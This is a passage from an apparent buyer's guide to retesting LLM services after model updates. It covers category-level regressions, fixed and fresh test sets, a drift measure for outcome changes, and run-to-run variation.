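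An update can also improve the overall score while making one category worse. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual study of coding tasks, results for database and login functions stayed stable across several Claude versions, but tasks that required a particular data format often failed after a version change. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day, but the function it wrote the next day failed a safety-related test. With so few trials, the difference could have been ordinary variation or the result of an unannounced change to the model.

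The buyer should keep a fixed set of test requests that covers its most important uses and past failures. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning such a set whenever the model, the prompts or the documents that the model consults change. *RADE* (2026) recommends adding fresh requests each time, because the fixed set may not represent new uses. It also gives a simple measure of change:

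drift = share of requests for which the old and new versions chose different outcomes,

where an outcome might be to answer, abstain or pass the request to a person. Drift shows which requests to inspect, not whether the new version is worse. It also misses a change from a correct answer to a wrong one, because both count as answering, so the buyer must score the answers as well.

Some results will change even without an update. When Lee repeated the same test, 115 results changed from right to wrong and 106 from wrong to right, so the total score barely changed even though about one result in 20 was different. The buyer should therefore test the old version twice and compare the changes between those two runs with the changes after an update.

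If the scores have really changed, the buyer should repeat the whole selection. For example, if an update raised C's privacy score from 55 to 88, C would dominate A, B and D, and the payroll service would no longer need B or a router.
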